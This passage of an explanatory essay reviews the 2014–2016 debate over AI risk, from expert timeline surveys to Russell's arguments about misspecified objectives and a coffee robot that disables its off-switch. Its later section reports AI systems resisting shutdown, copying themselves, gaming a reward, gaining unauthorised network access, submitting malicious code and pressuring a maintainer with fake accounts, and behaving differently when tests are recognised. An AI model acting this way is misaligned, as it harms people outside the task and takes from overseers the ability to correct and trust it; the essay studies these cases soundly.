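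Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported the survey that Bostrom had relied on in his book. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended conferences in Oxford on human-level AI, so many of them were already committed to the idea. The group that best reflected mainstream opinion was the 100 most-cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied. Their median dates were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

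In a survey question particularly relevant to Brooks, respondents could choose any number of approaches that might contribute most to such a machine. About 40% chose neural networks and 35% chose "embodied systems", meaning AI with a body, but only 4% chose robotics.

Oren Etzioni suspected that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he had a one-question poll sent to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers honoured for long records of achievement. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything beyond 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that most experts did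 not see superintelligence as a threat.

Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom predicted later dates than the experts he had surveyed. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Müller and Bostrom did ask about consequences in their survey, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. In his reply, Etzioni stressed the need for data and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

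The objection is right about the danger, but Etzioni's poll is still evidence about when researchers expected superintelligence. In 2016, hardly any of the senior researchers he polled expected it by 2041. A quarter said it would never arrive, a stronger claim than Brooks's that it would take centuries. A report that year from AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, expressed doubt that superhuman robots were possible. Russell was surprised to hear AI researchers say that superhuman AI could not exist.

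Early in 2017, Walsh asked three groups the same question as Müller and Bostrom (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). He wanted to know whether researchers outside the human-level AI community were more cautious, and they were. Robotics experts were slightly more cautious than other AI researchers. The median answer from 548 readers of a news website was 2039, more than 20 years earlier than either expert group's. Walsh thought the public needed to lower its expectations.

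The largest surveys come from Katja Grace and colleagues, who used a harder definition, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a different team, reported almost the same median date from a survey in late 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared surveys from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release and had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,714 answered the question about human-level AI.

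The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent figure, from a survey of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The panel's definition covers only non-physical work, but the AI must beat 90% of the professionals in every occupation at no more than five times their cost.

| Survey, with the year of the answers | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI |
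|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | All four groups | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most-cited AI authors | 2050 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | Machine-learning authors | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI authors | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 101 robotics experts | 2065 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Machine-learning authors | 2060 |
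| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI authors from six publication venues | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Brooks's "centuries" was later than the typical estimate in every survey, and Musk's "five year timeframe" was much earlier. In 2015 Ng refused to give a date, which was closer to what the evidence allowed. Some people who wanted more safety research also expected a long wait. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that their timelines were later than those of most AI scientists.

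The exact years are not very reliable. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, and the answers averaged 17 years ahead. They asked the other half for the chance by certain fixed years and got 34 years. When they asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, which sounds nearly the same, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. The 2026 figure is also easy to misread. The panel's median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 was 80%, so its answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

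The change from one survey to the next is more informative, because the questions stayed the same. The median date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Other methods now give earlier dates than the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power in the 2030s.

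The warnings are also regarded differently now because opinion about the danger has changed. Etzioni said in 2018 that the worry was fringe among AI scientists. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

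### The builders' markers, checked in 2026

Few of the builders gave dates, but they named things AI could not do. These can serve as markers of progress, though some are much easier to check than others.

In 2015, Ng pointed to poor translations as evidence that AI needed new algorithms. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that a system had matched professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. Other researchers soon found that readers still preferred the human translations when they saw whole articles instead of single sentences. Language models have since closed much of that gap, and people now use them for translation every day.

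Ng was right that machines learn less efficiently than people. A 13-year-old has heard or read at most about 100 million words, whereas Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion word fragments, over 100,000 times as many. But companies could supply that much text, and machines are inefficient mainly in their initial training. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

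The builders had also correctly identified what was missing. Ng and Bengio both said that AI needed to learn without human labels. Language models do this by learning to predict the next word of a text, which the text itself supplies. Bengio told Knight that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably well. Chatbots could do this for most ordinary paragraphs within about seven years.

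In January 2016 Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's researchers were "getting close" to a program that could win at Go. Within a day, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Bostrom was also wrong, since he had allowed about ten years for a program to do this.

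Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search through them as chess programs do. AlphaGo used one deep network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to examine only a small fraction of the possibilities. The networks learned first from records of human games, then from games AlphaGo played against itself. Many people had thought that Go required intuition, and deep learning supplied a working substitute. Brooks's distinction between performance and competence still applied, since AlphaGo could not discuss the game or play any other. It also needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Grace and colleagues therefore kept a harder milestone on their list: beating people at Go after practising on the same number of games.

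**Explanation and counterfactual reasoning.** The cat recogniser that Brooks described in 2014 could neither give explanations nor reason about counterfactuals. A current chatbot can say which features of a photograph suggest a cat and what would be different if the animal were a dog. It can also explain a chess move to a beginner, which was Brooks's test in 2015. Mathematical proofs often use counterfactual reasoning, by assuming something false to derive a contradiction. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

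Part of the marker remains, because an explanation can be sensible without being a true account of how the system reached its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined the inside of a Claude model while it added two numbers, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, but anyone who wants to rely on a machine's explanation needs to know that it may not match what the machine did.

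Brooks would take brain simulation seriously only if a simulated worm behaved in every way like a real one. The usual candidate is *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but it does not show how strong each connection is or how the cells change with experience, so it is not enough to run a simulation. In 2024 a team in Beijing modelled 136 of the cells in a virtual body, which wriggled towards food as a real worm does. Real worms do much more than that, so Brooks's scepticism about copying brains has held up. But the leading AI companies did not try to copy brains, so his worm test is a poor measure of their progress.

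Brooks's forecasts about the dexterity of robot hands have held up best, and other researchers agree that the problem is unsolved. The newest AI100 report, which Robohub covered in November 2026, lists AI with a body as one of the great open challenges.

**A lizard's intentionality.** Brooks thought AI could have this by 2044 with great luck, but he never said how to test for it, so whether AI has it now depends on what he meant. No robot can look after itself in the wild for months, as a lizard does. But software agents now work towards a goal for hours, choose their own intermediate steps and try something else when a step fails. Brooks also expected AI of that period to be hardly aware of people, whereas chatbots already adapt their answers to what a person seems to know and want.

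The length of task that AI systems can complete is a more useful measure of the work they now do than Brooks's comparison with animals. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates their "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Although METR's tasks leave out most jobs and all physical work, they cover the programming and experiments that go into AI research, the work most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

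Even recently, forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a stricter time horizon, which requires success on 80% of attempts. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models.

People who build AI now tend to underestimate how fast it will progress, the opposite of the mistake Dreyfus noticed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun human control. One of them, Stephanie Chan, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously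 wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Given their record, AI builders have no more right to be certain than Brooks had, but their tendency to underestimate progress is a reason to take early dates seriously.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did as much as anyone to create deep learning, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Around 2015 all three thought that human-level AI was a long way off. Hinton and Bengio changed their estimates in 2023, but LeCun still thinks that language models cannot lead to human-level AI, because they learn too little about the physical world.

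Hinton had never been as reassuring as Brooks. He told The New Yorker in November 2015 that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", but he also doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. According to Walsh, he and Brooks both answered Etzioni's poll a few months later. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

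Hinton's main reason was a comparison between language models and brains. For decades he had assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. But a large language model had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it knew far more facts than any one person. Hinton suspected that its method of learning might be better than the brain's. He also pointed out that thousands of identical copies of a model can each study something different and then share what they have learned directly, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing. Finally, he had come to doubt that people were so much better at learning from a few examples, because a trained language model could pick up a new task very quickly. This was an answer to Ng's argument based on translation.

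Bengio had told Knight in January 2016 that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI. He thought machines improved themselves only slowly and in specialised ways, and he worried more about military uses, manipulation and lost jobs. In July 2023 he told a committee of the US Senate that he and other researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. ChatGPT and its successor, GPT-4, had mastered language much sooner than he had expected. He thought they still lacked careful, step-by-step reasoning, but he was no longer sure this would take long to add. Like Hinton, he was impressed by how fast digital systems can share knowledge. He later said he had paid the danger so little attention partly because researchers want to feel good about their work.

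## Second dispute: whether a machine needs intentions or malice to be dangerous

Brooks, Ng, LeCun and Zuckerberg all thought that an intelligent machine would be safe unless it had something besides intelligence. Brooks thought a dangerous machine would need volition and enough understanding of people to mean them harm. Ng spoke of sentience and of software that might "turn evil". LeCun pointed to drives such as self-preservation, which a machine would have only if someone built them in. Zuckerberg was vaguer, but he expected machines to serve people unless their builders made a serious mistake.

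Volition, sentience and drives are different things. A chess program works towards checkmate without feeling anything, and a newborn feels hunger without having a plan. But arguments based on each concluded that the danger was remote or imaginary because existing methods did not supply the quality in question. The philosopher John Searle stated the premise most openly, in a review of Bostrom's book that MIRI quoted. He argued that only a real malicious motive would be worth worrying about, and that "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

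People who gave the warnings had invited this answer by comparing AI to a demon and to HAL, which both have wills of their own. Some of them still talk this way. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that "really doesn't want to be shut down", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The reply that a chatbot doesn't want anything addresses what Hinton said, but not the more careful argument that Stuart Russell set out in a few paragraphs in November 2014.

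### Russell's reply on Edge

Russell was responding to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay that Edge published four days after Brooks's blog post. In it, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that talk of autonomous machines distracted people from the real problem. He imagined cheap drones that could kill people, and thought it didn't matter whether terrorists or an AI sent them, because "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", the device that acts on the physical world.

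Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker also joined the discussion. Russell complained that many contributors were ignoring better arguments and answering weak ones, such as the idea that consciousness and evil intent would spontaneously emerge in a computer. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he thought it enough to have "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", and didn't claim to have proved that AI would end the world.

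Russell's argument starts from what AI researchers were already trying to build, a system that makes good decisions. The designer gives every possible outcome a score, and a good decision is the action with the highest expected score, which is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Russell saw two difficulties. The objective may be misspecified, meaning that the scores don't match what people value, because human values are very hard to write down. And any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources. These are instrumental goals, which help it do almost any task.

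Russell then explained why a small omission can do great damage. If a system can control many quantities but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt the objective and may help it slightly. If people care about one of those other quantities, the result may be terrible. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

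For example, a hospital might have 100 staff hours a day to divide between treating patients and cleaning. Each hour of treatment serves one patient. Each hour of cleaning, up to 50 hours, protects another 2% of the patients from infection. The managers have a program set the schedule to treat as many patients as possible, but they forget to mention infections.

| Hours of treatment | Hours of cleaning | Patients treated (the objective) | Patients treated who avoid infection |
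|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The managers would want the first row. A weak program that can move only ten hours produces the second, where 12 of the 60 patients get an infection. A program with full control of the schedule selects the last row, where every patient gets an infection and the score is perfect. Both programs have the same objective, so the extra harm comes entirely from the second program's greater power. That program has no feelings about patients, and making it more intelligent would not help.

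The example also shows the argument's limits. If the money for cleaning came from a separate budget, reducing it would not help the program meet its objective, which is why Russell wrote "often" rather than "always". The managers could also see the infections and correct the objective the next day. The danger is greatest when the harm is irreversible or the system can prevent the correction.

In his essay for MIRI, Rob Bensinger gave a real example of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and cost the company $440 million. The software efficiently did something nobody had intended. Bensinger also added physical danger to his comparison with Deep Blue by asking readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where the computer controlled a robotic knight that could crush them.

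The Knight Capital case is good evidence against the premise that harm requires intent, but it isn't evidence for instrumental goals, because the program made no plans and did nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. People have always known that machines can injure them by accident, so Bostrom and Russell also needed to claim that a capable system would resist correction. The later arguments were mostly about that claim.

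Lanier's point about actuators is partly right, since a program that can't affect anything is harmless. But it doesn't support the builders' premise, because if the drones are equally deadly whoever or whatever sends them, a machine's lack of malice doesn't make them safer. Russell had also imagined a system connected through the internet to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure. Such a system would already have actuators, including many that nobody had thought of as weapons.

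### Brooks on machines that understand the harm

Brooks did not discuss misspecified objectives in 2014. In a September 2017 blog essay about mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) discussed "misaligned values" separately from Hollywood's evil machines. He accepted a mild version of the problem and gave an example. After he bought an airline ticket, websites kept showing him advertisements for tickets to the same city, which he blamed on "poorly designed evaluation functions".

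But he rejected the paperclip example. He thought a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals could not exist "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. He wrote that it was "just plain dumb" to think technology might develop this way.

Two years later Russell answered that such a program would probably understand the harm. If its best plan causes problems for people, those problems must involve something people left out of its objective. The program can therefore know about them and still have no reason to avoid them. Russell compared this to a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better at driving. Likewise, a tobacco company can employ people who understand lung cancer well and still sell cigarettes.

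This answer is sound for the kind of machine Russell described, one that pursues a fixed objective as far as it can. Brooks also had to assume that a machine that understands what people want will act on it. Language models have made that assumption more plausible than it was in 2017. Users ask a chatbot for things in ordinary words instead of giving it a formula for scoring every state of the world. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people usually mean, including limits they leave unstated. If a factory manager asks a current chatbot how to make as many paperclips as possible, it will discuss machinery and suppliers.

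Developers still use scores to train these models, though, rewarding them for passing tests or for giving answers that people rate highly. A model can learn to do well on the tests in ways its developers would not approve of. Only experiments can show how reliably a model's knowledge of what people want controls what it does.

Brooks also pointed out that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses". Horses are stronger than people and have desires of their own. Brooks was right that people can use something safely without a proof that it is safe. But people managed horses because they were more intelligent than the horses, and they bred the ones that were easiest to handle. With a superintelligence, people would be in the horses' position. Russell made a similar point about chimpanzees, which survive because humans allow it.

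### LeCun, Russell and the robot that fetches coffee

LeCun gave the most developed case against the idea that machines would seek self-preservation. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that taking over the world would require human-level AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", and compared such a system to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He marked the post as not really serious. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, wrote that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI. He said the concern was instrumental goals that harm people incidentally.

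In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out their reasons in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those with one. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people tend to think intelligence and the desire to dominate go together. But orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so LeCun and Zador thought the systems' intelligence could "serve whatever goals we set for it".

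Bostrom agreed with much of this. His orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, as does Pinker's remark, quoted by MIRI, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". The disagreement is about what happens after someone gives the machine a goal. Bensinger answered Pinker with Bostrom's point about instrumental goals.

Russell challenged LeCun on this when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said that the best plan must include pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even if the robot has no hatred or survival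 instinct.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this works and where the critics' objections apply. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off.

| Robot's plan | Chance that the coffee arrives |
|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 99% |
| Disable the person, with no consequences | 100% |
| Disable the person, with a 5% risk that others then stop the robot | 95% |

If nothing else counts, the second plan beats the first. Zador objected that Russell had assumed there would be no consequences. People would retaliate, or might have built other robots to protect them, so attacking someone would make the coffee less likely to arrive. The third row shows that this objection can be correct, but it depends on the robot being weak. If the robot became capable enough to reduce the risk of retaliation below 1%, attacking would again be the better plan.

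LeCun instead argued that designers would put safeguards in the objective. If the coffee is worth one point, a penalty of more than 0.01 points for disabling the person is enough to make the robot leave them alone. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave such terms out. But the robot might then lock the kitchen door so that the person couldn't reach the switch, and the designers would need another penalty to prevent that. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there were too many such exceptions to list, and that companies had strong reasons to sell products before they got the objective right.

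LeCun also argued that people can change a machine's objective after seeing how it behaves. He considered this an advantage over the way society controls people, since laws and education can't rewrite anyone's instincts. His example was Facebook, which had stopped trying to maximise clicks, and later the time people spent in its app, after these objectives caused problems. Russell thought the example supported his own argument, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode "unremarkable", since mistakes happen with every technology and engineers correct them.

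Each of them was partly right. Capable engineers had chosen a bad objective, so making that mistake doesn't take unbelievable stupidity. They had also been able to replace it, because the system that selected posts could not stop them. By the end, LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He said perhaps they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could change.

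Bengio, who was moderating, identified the remaining difficulty. Mistakes were limited and local when agents were weak, but they do more harm and leave less time to react as agents become more powerful. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk of failure when human survival was at stake.

Later developments have weakened two of LeCun's other arguments. He said that a specialised machine built to destroy a rogue AI would always win, because specialised machines always beat general ones. General-purpose language models have since outperformed many specialised systems, including translation programs. He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. That was fair in 2019,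 but companies now sell agents that work for hours, making and revising their own plans.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thought that both sides had missed the main question. On his website, turntrout, he argued that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine will learn to seek it. A simple example shows why the probability might be high. Suppose that a robot could end up in 100 different situations, one of which is being switched off, and that someone picks at random which one it prefers. In 99 cases out of 100, it has a reason to stay switched on. But developers don't choose objectives at random, and training doesn't produce machines that find the best plan. The example makes Russell's conclusion plausible for very capable systems but is weak evidence about any particular product.

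Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligence works this way. She told Quanta Magazine that if she asked a person for coffee, they would not start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. That is true of people, but they have many other aims and would face serious consequences for hurting someone over a cup of coffee. Her example shows that an agent with enough other concerns behaves well, but not what an agent without them would do. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told the magazine that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body that it had to maintain. He may be right, but the coffee robot's calculation doesn't require it to care about surviving.

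Another suggestion was to give AI no explicit goals. Russell replied in slides for a January 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute (2017): "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel."

### What AI systems have done

In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI trained the agent to maximize them. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, hitting other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

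The boat is a real case of the problem in the hospital example. People who were thinking hard about objectives still chose a bad one, though nothing was at stake and they could stop the game at any time.

Evidence about self-preservation is harder to interpret. Hinton's story about the chatbot that didn't want to be shut down resembles an experiment by the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which a model learned that its company planned to replace it and then tried to copy itself to another server. Quanta Magazine pointed out that the researchers had told the model to achieve its long-term goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it documents that explained how it could copy itself. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model had developed a wish to live, but less of an objection to Russell's claim that a system with an overriding goal would protect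 itself in order to achieve it. Hinton made the same argument as Russell when the magazine asked him whether the model had a survival instinct.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test without any such overriding goal. It gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the script, even when told to allow the shutdown, and in some versions one model did so in up to 97% of runs. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with a clearer instruction that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the models they tested stopped interfering. The results support Russell, because models resisted being switched off although nobody had built in a drive to survive, but they also support LeCun, because a better instruction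 removed the behaviour in the models that DeepMind tested.

In 2026 models took harmful actions outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic attributed the conduct partly to biased reasoning and to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Only 9.2 million of them showed enough sign of internet access for a closer review, which Claude carried out, so the behaviour may be less rare than the larger number suggests.

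The most detailed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise in which several models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

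Nine of those ten runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 79 for the other models together. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI knew of no real-world harm and called the attempts unsuccessful in its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

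To investigate why this had happened, AISI researchers replayed the exercise in simulation and studied the model's written reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make attacks less frequent, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

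This is the closest thing yet to an experiment on Brooks's claim of 2017. A model that could identify an attack as harmful to people often went ahead anyway, so understanding the harm was not enough to prevent it. Russell's explanation is that the model knew about the harm and had no reason to avoid it. But the model may instead have treated the targets as imaginary while it was working and recognised them as real only when someone asked. Training that rewards success in simulated exercises could encourage this convenient assumption. Neither explanation requires malice, and a maintainer who received the malicious code would have been in the same danger either way.

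The incident is much weaker evidence about a takeover. The exercise itself called for hacking, so Mythos 5 was extending an assigned task rather than choosing a new one. Creating fake accounts was a step towards retrieving some data, which makes it an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense, but a very small one. To take over the world, a system would have to gain power and keep it while capable people tried to stop it. Mythos 5's attempts failed, and AISI discovered them on 28 July and changed its procedures. But AISI took up to three days to notice them, and a more capable model might have succeeded in that time.

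UK AISI has also published more reassuring results from tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously, but Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might behave differently because they recognised a test.

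The same doubt applies to the replays of the July exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it was training, engineers are correcting a fault after seeing it, as LeCun expected. If the models behaved better because they recognised the test, the improvement might disappear in real use. Mitchell, who rejects the idea that these systems have a will to survive, told Quanta Magazine that giving them access to things like people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

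## Third dispute: whether early safety work could be useful

Someone could accept that a machine might be dangerous without malice and still see no point in working on the problem in 2015. The builders gave three reasons for waiting. Brooks thought the danger was centuries away, and LeCun thought it was distant enough to ignore for the time being. Ng mainly objected that nobody could yet work on the problem productively, which was the point of his comparison with overpopulation on Mars. He also thought the subject drew attention away from the nearer harm of lost jobs, and Zuckerberg thought it drew attention away from disease and violence.

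Even if superintelligence is far off, none of these objections follows. The safety problem may take longer to solve than superintelligence takes to arrive. Distance is also a poor guide to whether people can make progress, since astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead while nobody can predict an earthquake next week. Whether safety research takes anything away from work on jobs or disease depends on budgets and people's time.

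Many people on the other side agreed that the danger was distant. When LeCun wrote in 2016 that any risk was at least a few decades away, Muehlhauser answered, "Yes, that's probably right," and added that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along. Rob Bensinger argued similarly in his essay for MIRI that Bostrom's institute studied technology on a scale of centuries, so it would have been out of character for Bostrom to lose interest on learning that a critical invention was 50 years off.

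### When to start on a distant problem

Stuart Russell gave two answers to the Mars comparison in 2019. In the first, he imagined astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Russell argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. The right time to start depends on both when the danger arrives and how long a solution takes.

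Russell also answered that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody seems likely to move billions of people there. But companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable, with little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. Russell thought this was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

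Ng's version of the Mars story is about crowding, which gives plenty of warning, while Russell's is about a lack of air, which kills the first people to arrive. Russell's is the better comparison if the first very capable systems could do irreversible harm, and Ng's is better if the danger would grow gradually and visibly.

The asteroid comparison makes early work on AI safety look easier than it was. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path, and engineers understand the physics of pushing it aside. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour, although no known asteroid was threatening Earth. In 2015 nobody could describe human-level AI in comparable detail.

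Bensinger wrote that it would be little comfort to learn that human-level AI was 200 years away if safe human-level AI was 250 years away. He expected safety to take longer because it usually lags behind capability. He quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who explained that researchers find it uninteresting to secure a new capability until someone has shown that the capability is possible, and that security attracts less investment because it brings in no profit of its own.

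These arguments amount to a simple rule:

latest safe starting date = date of arrival − time needed for a solution

In Bensinger's case the answer is 200 − 250 = −50, so people should have started 50 years ago.

Nobody knows either number, but the rule also works with probabilities. Suppose someone in 2015 gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 20 years, a 40% chance of arriving in 50 years and a 50% chance of arriving in 200 years. The same person thinks making it safe will take 10 years of work (30% likely), 30 years (50%) or 60 years (20%), regardless of when the AI arrives. The table shows the chance that the solution comes too late.

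| Human-level AI arrives in | Probability | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| 50 years | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| 200 years | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 15% | 38% |

This person sees an even chance that human-level AI is two centuries away, yet waiting 25 years would more than double the chance of being too late. Waiting makes sense only for someone nearly certain of the last row. Brooks was, but his evidence did not justify that much certainty.

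The calculation counts a year of work in 2015 as equal to a year of work in 2040, and Ng could reject it for that reason.

### Preparing for a technology nobody has built

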